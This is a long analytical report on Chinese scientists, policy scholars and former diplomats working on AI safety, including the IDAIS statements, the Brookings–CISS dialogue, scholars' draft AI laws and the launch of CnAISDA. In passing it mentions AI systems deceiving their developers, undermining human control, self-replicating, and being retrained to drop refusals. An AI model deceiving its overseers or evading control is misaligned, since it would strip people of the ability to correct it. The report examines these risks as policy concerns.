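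Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan also co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Science* published on 20 May 2024. The paper is a later version of the article they had signed in October 2023. It argues that companies are building systems that can pursue goals on their own, and that this could result in "an irreversible loss of human control". It also repeats the call for technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A week after publication, Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) published a Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

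The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. The first edition covered how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems and how to control them once they are in use. A second meeting, in May 2026, added ways for society to withstand failures that still occur. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse of Concordia AI among the 14 members of the steering committee. Contributors also came from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Ant Group and CAICT.

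Supporting the Consensus required less of them than the IDAIS statements did, because the Consensus is explicitly "not a policy document" and its contributors speak only for themselves. But it treats Yao's worry as a current one. According to the Consensus, models that undermine human control are now a major problem for safety testing in practice, and developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which makes the oversight harder for people to check.

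The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to its first version, in May 2024. Singer and colleagues count three leading Chinese scientists in oversight roles for the 2025 edition, including Zeng Yi and Zhang, who was again a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Chinese experts therefore helped shape a shared account of the evidence, though advisers do not necessarily agree with every finding.

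### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme technological risks, released a much more radical text. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it (reproduced in plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*). The statement leaves open how to measure either condition and who would enforce the ban.

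At least five prominent Chinese figures appear to have signed:

- Yao is on the list of notable signatories that the Future of Life Institute published.
- Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, is on the same list.
- Zhang Ya-Qin signed too, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.
- Zeng Yi and Xue Lan were also part of it, by Zeng's account at an event with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, which the newsletter Pekingnology transcribed.

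The statement follows from what Yao had been saying. If nobody can guarantee that a machine smarter than people will be safe, it makes sense not to build one until somebody can. Supporting it was a bigger step for Zhang Ya-Qin, who a year earlier had described AI beyond human intelligence as a goal for researchers. He can hold both positions if he thinks scientists will eventually meet the conditions, but until then the ban would stop work he had encouraged.

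Zhang Peng is the most surprising signatory, because his company competes to build the most capable models in China. Signing carried little risk for him while no government was planning such a ban, but he publicly asked for a limit on his own business, which few heads of AI companies anywhere have done.

### Do they help to build what they warn about?

Both men also help the industry whose products worry them, and a critic could fairly say they are speeding up the AI race while wanting others to slow it down. The Yao Class supplies founders and researchers to AI companies, and the College of AI exists to do pioneering research and train top talent. Zhang's institute works on robots and driverless cars, and he predicts that the business opportunities of the AI era will be at least 100 times those of the personal computer era.

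Neither man seems to have answered this criticism directly, though Zhang comes closest in the AIR text. Some technologists think they should finish building their models before the government regulates them. Zhang says this is wrong because by then it may be too late. He wants officials involved from the start and technical people working on risk now, so that researchers, companies and government advance together rather than as opponents. On that view, it helps to have well-trained people inside the companies, because somebody there has to do the safety work.

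In 2024 Sheehan found that most Chinese work on frontier safety came from university groups and that the leading AI companies had published relatively little. Training good engineers had evidently not been enough to make their employers publish on safety. Yao's college has at least taken up the subject, and in March 2026 it held a joint seminar with the Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that organises IDAIS.

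The criticism is also no reason to think the warnings are insincere. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton trained many of the people who now build Western models. Yao and Zhang would have an easier time with students, companies and funders if they played down the dangers. A better test of Zhang's argument would be whether his institute and Yao's put 10 per cent of their large-model budgets into research on the risks.

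## Tsinghua's policy scholars and former diplomats: Xue Lan, Fu Ying and their institutes

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin can explain why an AI system might become dangerous. Two more institutes at Tsinghua specialise in persuading rival governments to act on that risk. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), under the policy scholar Xue Lan, works on rules and on the organisations that could apply them. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), founded by the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, works on military risk and relations with the United States.

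I-AIIG makes recommendations on Chinese AI policy, studies what other countries do and holds international conferences, with frontier AI as one topic among several. CISS runs small closed meetings where security scholars and retired officers discuss how AI might start or worsen a war.

### Xue Lan and the global public good

Xue is dean of both I-AIIG and Schwarzman College, according to Pekingnology (2026). About 80 per cent of the students in the college's master's programme come from outside China, so he meets far more foreigners than most Chinese policy advisers do.

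Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council. His best-documented advisory work is for the science ministry, whose expert committee he chaired when it wrote the 2019 and 2021 principles. Beijing Normal University's *Public Policy Challenges in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists him as one of the leaders of a State Council panel on public administration as an academic discipline. That panel deals with university degrees, so a State Council title does not always mean that he advises on AI.

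In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a report, with Xue as lead drafter, that treats AI safety as a global public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A published method for stopping models from deceiving their developers would come close, since any developer could use it. But if each country waits for others to pay for the research, too little gets done, which is why there is a case for sharing both the costs and the results.

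The idea does not fit all safety work. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain knowledge that no government wants to publish. Methods that make a model more reliable also make it a better product, so companies have a reason to keep these methods secret. The label also does not determine who should pay for safety work.

The phrase has still proved popular. Xue and the other signatories used it at the IDAIS meeting in Venice two months later. In March 2025, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Trager, Salem et al., 2025) took up the idea, with co-authors from Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

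The meaning of "global public good" can shift, though. Sun Chenghao of CISS has proposed cooperation on AI itself as a global public good, with pilot projects in climate monitoring and smart agriculture. His essay is in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Sharing AI is mostly about access, an issue China has used to court developing countries at the UN. A foreign negotiator who agrees to discuss one kind of public good may find the other on the agenda too.

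Xue wants the UN at the centre of cooperation because its 193 members give it legitimacy. He told the People's Daily in July 2026 that the new World AI Cooperation Organization should turn shared ideas into action. Most of the organisation's founding countries are in the Global South, and Xue says that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models. The organisation could therefore do a lot to spread AI, but little about the most dangerous systems without American cooperation.

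### Fu Ying's move from diplomacy to AI

Fu was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain before becoming a vice foreign minister, and she later chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. In 2019 she led the development of a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be *anquan* and controllable. This wording is close to the Party formula that Sheehan traced to national security, so it is weak evidence of how much she worried about accidents.

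Fu was clearer that November at a forum in Beijing, where she told Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together. If countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She repeated the story in Paris in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), and the case for cooperation remains her main argument.

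In Paris, Fu Ying spoke beside Yoshua Bengio at an event held around the AI Action Summit, where she also presented CnAISDA. Zhao reported in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* that Fu wanted the two countries to tackle the risks jointly but thought the prospects were bleak.

The BBC and CISS reported the event differently. In the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanks Bengio for his "very, very long" International AI Safety Report and admits that she has not finished it. She also says that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems". CISS left out both remarks. Its article says that the report received much attention in China, and it criticises at some length American efforts to block Chinese technology. The article also draws on her other remarks at the summit, which may explain part of the difference.

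A year later, at the Munich Security Conference, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, according to AI Safety in China. As summarized in China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* (2026), her reflections after the conference were mostly about Europe, Japan and American policy, and mentioned technology only in passing. AI is one item in Fu's much wider diplomatic agenda, whereas Yao's public warnings are about the technology itself.

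### Are open-weight models safer?

Fu and Bengio disagreed in Paris about whether developers should release their models openly. They spoke of "open source", but the models from China's DeepSeek, which had just drawn worldwide attention, are open-weight, meaning people can download the trained parameters but not the training data.

Fu argued that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the secrecy of the large American companies was more worrying. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that outsiders can spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

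His concession supports the first half of Fu's claim, about detecting problems. A researcher with the weights can study a model's inner workings and test it without asking permission. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access the company gives them.

Solving the problems is harder. When programmers repair ordinary open-source software, most users install the new version because they want the flaw gone. A criminal who has downloaded a model that helps with cyberattacks has no reason to swap it for a safer one, and the developer cannot take it back. The criminal can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for abuse, close accounts and change the model for all users at once.

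Fu therefore has the better argument about accidental flaws, and Bengio about deliberate misuse. Which matters more depends on what the model can do. If an open chatbot gives poor legal advice, many critics will improve it. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, someone might do irreversible harm before critics had fixed it. Fu's position gets weaker as models become more capable, unless developers find safeguards that survive retraining. Closed models aren't guaranteed to be safe either, since thieves can steal their weights and a careless company can hide its mistakes.

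CISS has paid growing attention to the danger Bengio raised. In February 2026 it held the fifth round of a separate dialogue with European experts, which dealt with the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors, according to CISS's *CISS Hosts the 5th Round of "China-Europe Dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote that year that small groups or even individuals might gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. She did not discuss open-weight release, although it is one way such people could obtain a capable model.

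Fu's view also suits Chinese companies, which compete with American rivals by giving their models away. American companies that sell access to closed models have an equally strong interest in the opposite view. These commercial interests don't make either view wrong.

### Inside the dialogue with Brookings

CISS began its Track II dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, in October 2019. Participants described its origins at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025). Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, feared an arms race in which neither the United States nor China understood what the other was doing. He also thought that norms could start between two superpowers and spread, as some nuclear norms had. Brookings approached Fu after a session on AI at a Tsinghua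 forum in July 2019. The two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Two foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have funded the meetings.

Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden. His colleagues include other former officials and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team. Two are retired senior colonels who taught or did research at China's National Defense University. Others study military law, cybersecurity and foreign policy. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so outsiders cannot fully judge how close the team is to the government.

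Judging by the titles given, only one of the 17, Liu Wei, runs a technical laboratory. Sun, a member of the team, saw this as a general weakness. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) wrote that most people in Track II dialogues on AI came from foreign policy or the military. They wanted more scientists and people from industry, who could turn the talks towards practical problems such as safety tests.

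The choice of Chinese participants affects what foreigners hear. Ryan Hass of Brookings said in January 2025 that the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical about AGI than the Americans. One of them, Lu Chuanying, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, while Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely divided. Six months later, Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than anticipated. An American who knew only the CISS team could have badly misjudged what China's leading computer scientists thought.

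In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considers these memos among the most useful things the teams did. A government that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners too, and the memos gave both teams evidence against that belief.

Schneider later introduced hypothetical crises, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon, and the teams went on to discuss disinformation and nuclear weapons. She wrote the scenarios so that either country could have been at fault. When the teams met in person, Chinese and American players sometimes joined the same side. The games exposed misunderstandings, and each country's choice of scenario showed what it feared most.

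### One project, two glossaries

The dialogue's most visible product is a pair of glossaries. CISS reported in April 2024 that it had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and that 25 of them had reached "joint interpretation". Hass and Kahl wrote that month in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams had compared their governments' definitions of the first six terms and had not tried to agree on shared definitions.

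The teams' publications fit the American description better. Each side issued its own list in August 2024 and has since added to it. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The table compares three entries in the American glossary (Brookings, 2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

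| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on, even if an operator can override it | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human prediction; otherwise open to regulation |
| Meaningful human control | Informed human decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training | Not an official military term; humans confirm critical steps, such as checking the target, before a strike |
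| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system | People can understand how a system works, but without harm to national interests |

The Chinese entry on weapons quotes government policy. Read literally, it classes a weapon as "unacceptable" only if it has all five features, so a weapon with an off switch would not qualify, however many targets it chose by itself. China could support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons and give up very little. The American definition covers many more weapons but does not call for a ban on any of them.

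The American experts also define an existential risk as one that could permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. That would be worse than any disaster in history, but most people would survive it, unlike the extinction that Chinese scientists warned of when they signed the 2023 statement.

### What the dialogue achieved

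Kahl said in January 2025 that the talks had revealed a shared aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle in Lima two months earlier. Andrew Forrest, who founded Minderoo, went further and made the very large claim that the presidents' agreement originated in the glossary.

Forrest's version is hard to accept, because Hass and Kahl had announced the teams' understanding on nuclear weapons in April 2024, four months before either glossary came out. Kahl's is more plausible, because the announcement came well before Lima and his team included many people who knew how to reach officials. But the idea was also circulating elsewhere, and Zeng Yi had put it to the Security Council in July 2023. AI Safety in China credits the official Geneva talks of May 2024 with producing the agreement. Hass later called those talks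 "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), though diplomats may have made progress afterwards. The dialogue probably helped make the principle familiar on both sides, but only the two governments' records could show whether it did more.

Hass and Kahl also reported agreement that AI-enabled weapons should obey the laws of war and stay under appropriate human oversight. Fu writes in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that the project has also worked on a ban on using such weapons against nuclear power plants and large dams, but Hass and Kahl did not list this among the agreements. None of this binds either country's military. Schneider noted in 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for similar documents from China. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches differed, none of the Chinese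 panellists answered.

Xiao is more modest. She believes the teams met their original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but admits that political tension limited their progress. The long run of meetings supports her first point. David Edelman, another American participant, said that the two governments keep "total deniability" over whatever such dialogues produce. This makes it easier for them to tolerate the meetings, but it also makes the meetings' influence very hard to prove.

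The disagreements are easier to document because four participants published theirs. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposed ways to decide which military AI risks the two countries should tackle first. Kahl replied that observers can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI, and that inspections thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets. He suggested steps that need less inspection, such as advance notice of drone-swarm exercises and a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Sun warned that "human control" can mean a person who merely approves the machine's choice.

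Xiao began by describing American export controls and technology alliances as sources of mistrust, and called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Kahl pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons at the height of the Cold War. They did so with little trust in each other, which suggests that practical agreements can come first. But those agreements covered missiles, which are much easier to count than software.

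### What a former diplomat can and cannot do

Fu brings diplomatic experience and contacts to such a dialogue that Yao could not. Brookings took its proposal to her, and the institute she founded could assemble retired officers willing to discuss nuclear war with Americans. After decades in the foreign ministry, she is likely to know which wording Chinese officials could accept and who should hear about a new American idea. When she said in Paris that CnAISDA had government support, listeners had good reason to believe her. Yao cannot speak with the same authority about what Beijing might agree to, though he can explain far better why a model might deceive its developers.

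Foreigners may doubt whether Fu speaks for herself. In her essay on major powers and AI, she writes that Xi's thought on diplomacy has guided China's responsible approach, and she accuses the United States of a "Cold War mentality". She criticizes American policy and Kissinger's book on AI, but not Chinese policy. She may believe all of this, or she may need to write it to remain useful in Beijing.

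Like Fu, Kahl and Hass are former officials whose views reflect their time in government. But Hass could publicly call the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks "diplomatically unprepared". The closest Fu came to such criticism was her comment in Paris that China's progress was fast but full of problems, and she did not say what the problems were.

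## How Chinese experts advise the government on AI

Scientists and scholars such as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying can agree with foreigners on a great deal, but officials in Beijing write the rules. Those officials often ask outside experts for help with AI, and experts also offer ideas unprompted. Some of these ideas end up in binding rules, though it is usually hard to tell how.

### From an idea to a rule

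The best-documented example is a clause about delivery workers in China's first binding AI regulation, which covers the algorithms that recommend content online. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, worked backwards from the final text to find out where its parts came from. The clause developed in four steps:

1. Chinese sociologists studied the working conditions of delivery workers.
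2. In 2020 a magazine drew on their research for an article about food couriers whom delivery algorithms were exploiting and putting in danger. It went viral and caused a public outcry.
3. The CAC was already preparing rules, because the Party feared losing control over which news people saw. It added protections for workers and published a draft in August 2021.
4. Three other agencies joined the CAC in signing the final version that December, and it took effect in March 2022.

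Companies must now ensure fair pay and adequate rest for workers scheduled by algorithms. Sociologists supplied evidence for this requirement, but it also took a journalist, public anger and a regulator that already wanted to act.

Sheehan calls China's general process for making AI policy a "policy funnel". Its four layers are real-world events, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which academics and companies argue over proposals, and the bureaucracy that drafts the rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the direction but does not appear to write specific AI regulations.

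Experts on catastrophic risk can advise the government more directly than the sociologists could. Some sit on ministry committees, such as the science ministry group that wrote the 2021 Ethical Norms. Others work at institutes that officials consult regularly. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) names CAICT and Xue's institute at Tsinghua as two that contribute to rulemaking.

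Scholars and think tanks also write confidential reports for leaders, known as *neican* (内参, "internal reference"). A leader who finds one useful may write a comment on it, called a *pishi* (批示), and send it to an agency, which then has a strong reason to act. This may be the quickest route, but outsiders rarely learn of a report unless its author or the author's employer mentions it.

Experts who help draft government plans have a say in the wording. Xu Ye, of a think tank under the science ministry, helped draft the 2017 AI plan and several of China's five-year plans. In March 2025, according to AI Safety in China, Xu co-wrote an article warning that people could use AI to create bioweapons or new toxins and proposing mandatory registration for institutions working on such dual-use technologies. Experts can also do drafting work on standards committees such as TC260.

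Finally, an expert can test an idea in public. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, the international relations scholar who has doubted that current methods will lead to AGI, argued in a journal run by the People's Daily that existential risk from AI belongs on the national security agenda. He also wanted an institution to coordinate safety work between government and industry, and mentioned the American AI safety institute as a possible model. Publication in a Party journal shows other scholars that they can probably make the same argument. But China launched CnAISDA the same month, so Lu's essay is very unlikely to have caused the launch.

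### What experts and officials gain from each other

Two legal scholars are good examples of policy entrepreneurs, people who put time and reputation into getting an idea adopted as policy, usually from outside the deciding body. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) has led three versions of a model AI law. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law leads a rival draft, and was a member of the UN's advisory body on AI alongside Zeng Yi.

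Expert advisers offer officials knowledge, foreign contacts and prestige. The foreign contacts are useful because Chinese regulators are willing to borrow ideas from other countries. Sheehan found, for example, that Chinese academics, journalists and companies had studied New York City's rules on algorithmic transparency. The 2025 version of Zhou's model law includes a clause protecting whistleblowers in AI companies, which resembles draft legislation in California. Prestige helps when officials have to defend a policy, because a Turing Award winner or a UN adviser is harder to dismiss than a civil servant.

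Experts need appointments, research money, access to officials and permission to keep meeting foreigners, all of which officials can take away. An expert therefore has good reason to present a new idea as a way of carrying out something Xi has already requested. This makes the idea safer to propose and easier to accept, but it also makes its origin harder to trace.

### The Politburo's study sessions on AI

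The Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, regularly holds study sessions where an expert lectures and Xi gives a speech. The leadership chooses the subject and the speaker. The lecturer at the October 2018 session on AI was Wen Gao, the laboratory director who told WAIC in 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility.

The next session on AI took place on 25 April 2025. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, an expert in computer vision and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He had been a delegate to three Party congresses and had rarely discussed large models in public. AI Safety in China took the choice as a sign that the leadership was interested in AI generally and not only in frontier models. Yao or Zeng would have been more obvious choices for a lecture on superintelligence.

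Xi told the session that AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had never before used about AI. He called for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", which was much more specific than the language of 2018. But he also spoke at length about chips, basic research and industrial uses of AI, and neither AGI nor generative AI appears in the official account.

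Three official texts took up these themes within about six months:

- In May 2025 the government's first white paper on national security called for systems to supervise and evaluate AI safety and for rapid responses to risks, according to AI Safety in China.
- In September TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies. They sort incidents into four levels of severity and tell companies to set up response teams, run drills and report significant incidents to regulators.
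- In October the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It promises better risk monitoring and safety supervision but places no new duties on developers.

The emergency guidelines come closest to what Xi asked for. They deal with harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, but do not mention loss of control. As AI Safety in China pointed out, they closely follow China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents, so the drafters could have written most of them without consulting anyone who studies frontier AI. Zheng's contribution is unknown, because official accounts of study sessions report Xi's speech in detail but not the lecture.

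Xi also told the session that AI could be a "global public good". Xue had applied the same phrase to AI safety nine months earlier, but this is weak evidence that Xue influenced him. Xi was talking about AI itself and about helping developing countries obtain it. He had also used the phrase in diplomacy well before Xue's report, promising in 2020 to make a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine a global public good.

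### The scholars' draft AI laws

A national AI law would rank above the CAC's measures and could bind every ministry. According to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on one. No official draft has appeared, but several groups of scholars have published drafts of their own.

| Draft | Who wrote it | What it would mean for frontier developers |
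|---|---|---|
| Model Law, August 2023, with new versions in 2024 and 2025 | A CASS group under Zhou Hui | A licence for high-risk activities, separate duties for large general-purpose models, and protection for whistleblowers |
| Scholars' draft, March 2024 | A group including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun | Closer supervision of "critical AI", liability in specified cases, and penalties |
| AI Basic Law, April 2026 | Nanjing University scholars under Chen Kun | General duties for developers, with the details left to later regulations |
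| Expert draft 1.0, October 2026 | Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes | Rules on training data and on liability for wrong answers, with less repeated compliance work |

The CASS draft is the strictest of the four. It would also create a dedicated AI regulator, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Licensing matters for catastrophic risk because a regulator can refuse a licence before any harm occurs. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* gives a good deal of attention to liability, which usually applies after the harm. That works for a defective product but would do little good after an irreversible disaster.

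Ng noted in 2024 that both early drafts had special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. In China the exemptions could matter more than the requirements, because many leading developers give their models away. In May 2025 Zhang Linghan and a colleague proposed strict conditions for an exemption. Publishing a model's weights would not be enough to qualify, and making any money from the model might disqualify it. Under those conditions the law would probably still apply to many commercial open-weight models.

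The two newer drafts focus less on frontier models. The Nanjing group's draft is 13 pages, less than half the length of the earlier drafts. It would ban uses such as terrorism and mass unlawful surveillance, and it classes as high-risk any system that might cause "systemic risk" through its power to make automated decisions or spread widely. A regulator could apply that category to a frontier model, but would first have to define "systemic risk". Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduced the Zhejiang draft with questions about illustrators' copyright, chatbots' mistakes and face-swapped videos. Scholars told Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, that the draft also addresses companies' complaints about too many approvals and the burden on small firms.

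Zhou has gone furthest on extreme risk, though in an essay rather than in his model law. In late 2025 he cited scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, with strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. AI Safety in China reports that he also acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether a comprehensive law is needed.

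### Why the government chose narrower rules first

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law for submission to the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The 2025 plan dropped it and referred only to advancing legislation for AI's "healthy development". Ng reported that by then a senior NPC official had suggested that China should apply existing rules flexibly and try out policies locally before passing a national law.

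Zhang Linghan, who led work on a draft AI law, explained the change to the public in two newspaper essays defending the government's decision to wait. She argued that the government had not given up on legislation but wanted to change many laws instead of rushing out a single one. It could, for example, revise the Road Traffic Safety Law to deal with assisted driving, issue "small, fast, and targeted" regulations elsewhere, and build towards a comprehensive law later. She may have found this approach sensible, and it also left open the possibility that her draft would be used.

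Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou, gave reasons for waiting in an interview with the newspaper Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He said industries use AI so differently that a law covering them all might contain little but vague principles, and that court cases and local experiments would give lawmakers something to work from. Zhou disagrees with waiting because he thinks AI's systemic risks call for early and comprehensive rules.

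Several experts told the Procuratorial Daily, in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), that regulators face the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody can foresee its effects, and much harder to control by the time the effects are clear. Zhi's approach suits harms that start small and that regulators can learn from, such as bad recommendations or copyright disputes, while Zhou's suits a danger that regulators might have only one chance to prevent.

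Growth was also a consideration. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders became more confident after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and pressed local governments to adopt AI faster. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that a unified AI law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology, and one called it "not advisable".

The official wording changed again a month later, on 11 May 2026, when the State Council published a plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, together with narrower rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The NPC's plan was more cautious and left the timing of any debate open. That summer, a spokesman for the NDRC, the planning agency, promised faster work on an AI law, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

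On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said China would speed up "basic" and comprehensive AI legislation while continuing with the narrower rules. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI law. The statement was mostly a firmer version of the May plan, and Caixin reported no draft date or details on frontier models.

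### How much influence do experts have?

*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, concluded that scholars were still arguing intensely about AI governance but seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". It also judged that the CAC preferred to work through TC260's frameworks and was in no hurry to issue new binding rules.

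Expert concerns can be dropped when technical guidance becomes a national standard. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on generative AI that advised companies to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The draft national standard based on it, released that May, left out this advice, as did the final version in April 2025. The omission matters because companies rely on the standard at registration. The published texts do not show who removed the advice or why.

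Zeng's work with the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, had a similarly limited reception. In November 2025 an expert group that he co-led published a report there on threats to human survival, which proposed international procedures to halt the deployment of dangerous models. The official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. The CAC may still have read the report, and it at least treated the subject as legitimate by giving Zeng's group a place at its conference.

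The history of the earlier regulations is more encouraging for experts. Besides the clause on couriers, Sheehan traced the name of a 2022 regulation, "deep synthesis", to the technology company Tencent, which promoted the term as a milder alternative to "deepfakes". The term was rare enough to follow from the company to the regulator, which makes this unusually good evidence of outside influence. In both cases, though, outsiders changed or added to rules that the Party already wanted for its own reasons, rather than persuading a reluctant government to regulate something new.

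Scholars of catastrophic risk need to influence what the government decides, and similar wording in their proposals and government plans is not enough to prove that they have. In April 2026, the Nanjing group proposed a short basic law with more detailed rules beneath it, and a month later the State Council announced a plan with roughly that structure. But Zhang Linghan had described a similar combination in 2025, and officials had probably been working on the plan before the Nanjing draft came out.

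To show convincingly that an expert influenced a rule, researchers would need a dated memo or draft in which the expert proposed something specific, and evidence that officials received it before they decided. They would also need successive drafts of the rule that show the proposal being added, and ideally a leader's written comment or an official's account of why it was added. Records of what other advisers recommended at the time would also help, since officials may have heard the same idea from several people. China keeps most such records secret, so the public evidence for experts' influence on frontier AI policy is weaker than the evidence on couriers and deepfakes, even if their actual influence is greater.

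## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is one of the clearer signs that experts on catastrophic risk can influence the Chinese government. In July 2024, leading scientists publicly called for a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Seven months later, they helped launch one with government support. But the association is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad, and it has no visible power to test or supervise AI at home.

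### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and other governments soon followed. The British and American institutes both test advanced models, and between them they also do technical research, contribute to standards and work with foreign counterparts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of countries declared that they wanted to build an international network for AI safety science. Chinese representatives attended but did not sign, as Elmgren and Guest noted in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (November 2024).

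The next month, several Chinese panellists at BAAI's conference publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for one so that China could join the growing network.

The Party's Third Plenum met that month and called for a supervision system for AI *anquan*. Singer and colleagues report that some people took this as a sign that the leadership might prioritize frontier AI safety. The decision did not mention an institute or specify which risks it meant, and the official explainer referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the People's Daily, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. That was one official's reading, but it shows the clause was broad enough for supporters of an institute to use.

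Several groups were soon competing for the role. A body with a name similar to those of the foreign institutes opened in Shanghai in July, and Zeng Yi's Beijing-AISI followed in September. The British institute met the Beijing group in October. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute also appeared. Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations in September with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name. Someone had therefore settled on a network, or was at least promoting one, about five months before the launch.

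Pressure also came from abroad. The United States was due to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, foreign experts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one, while parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it.

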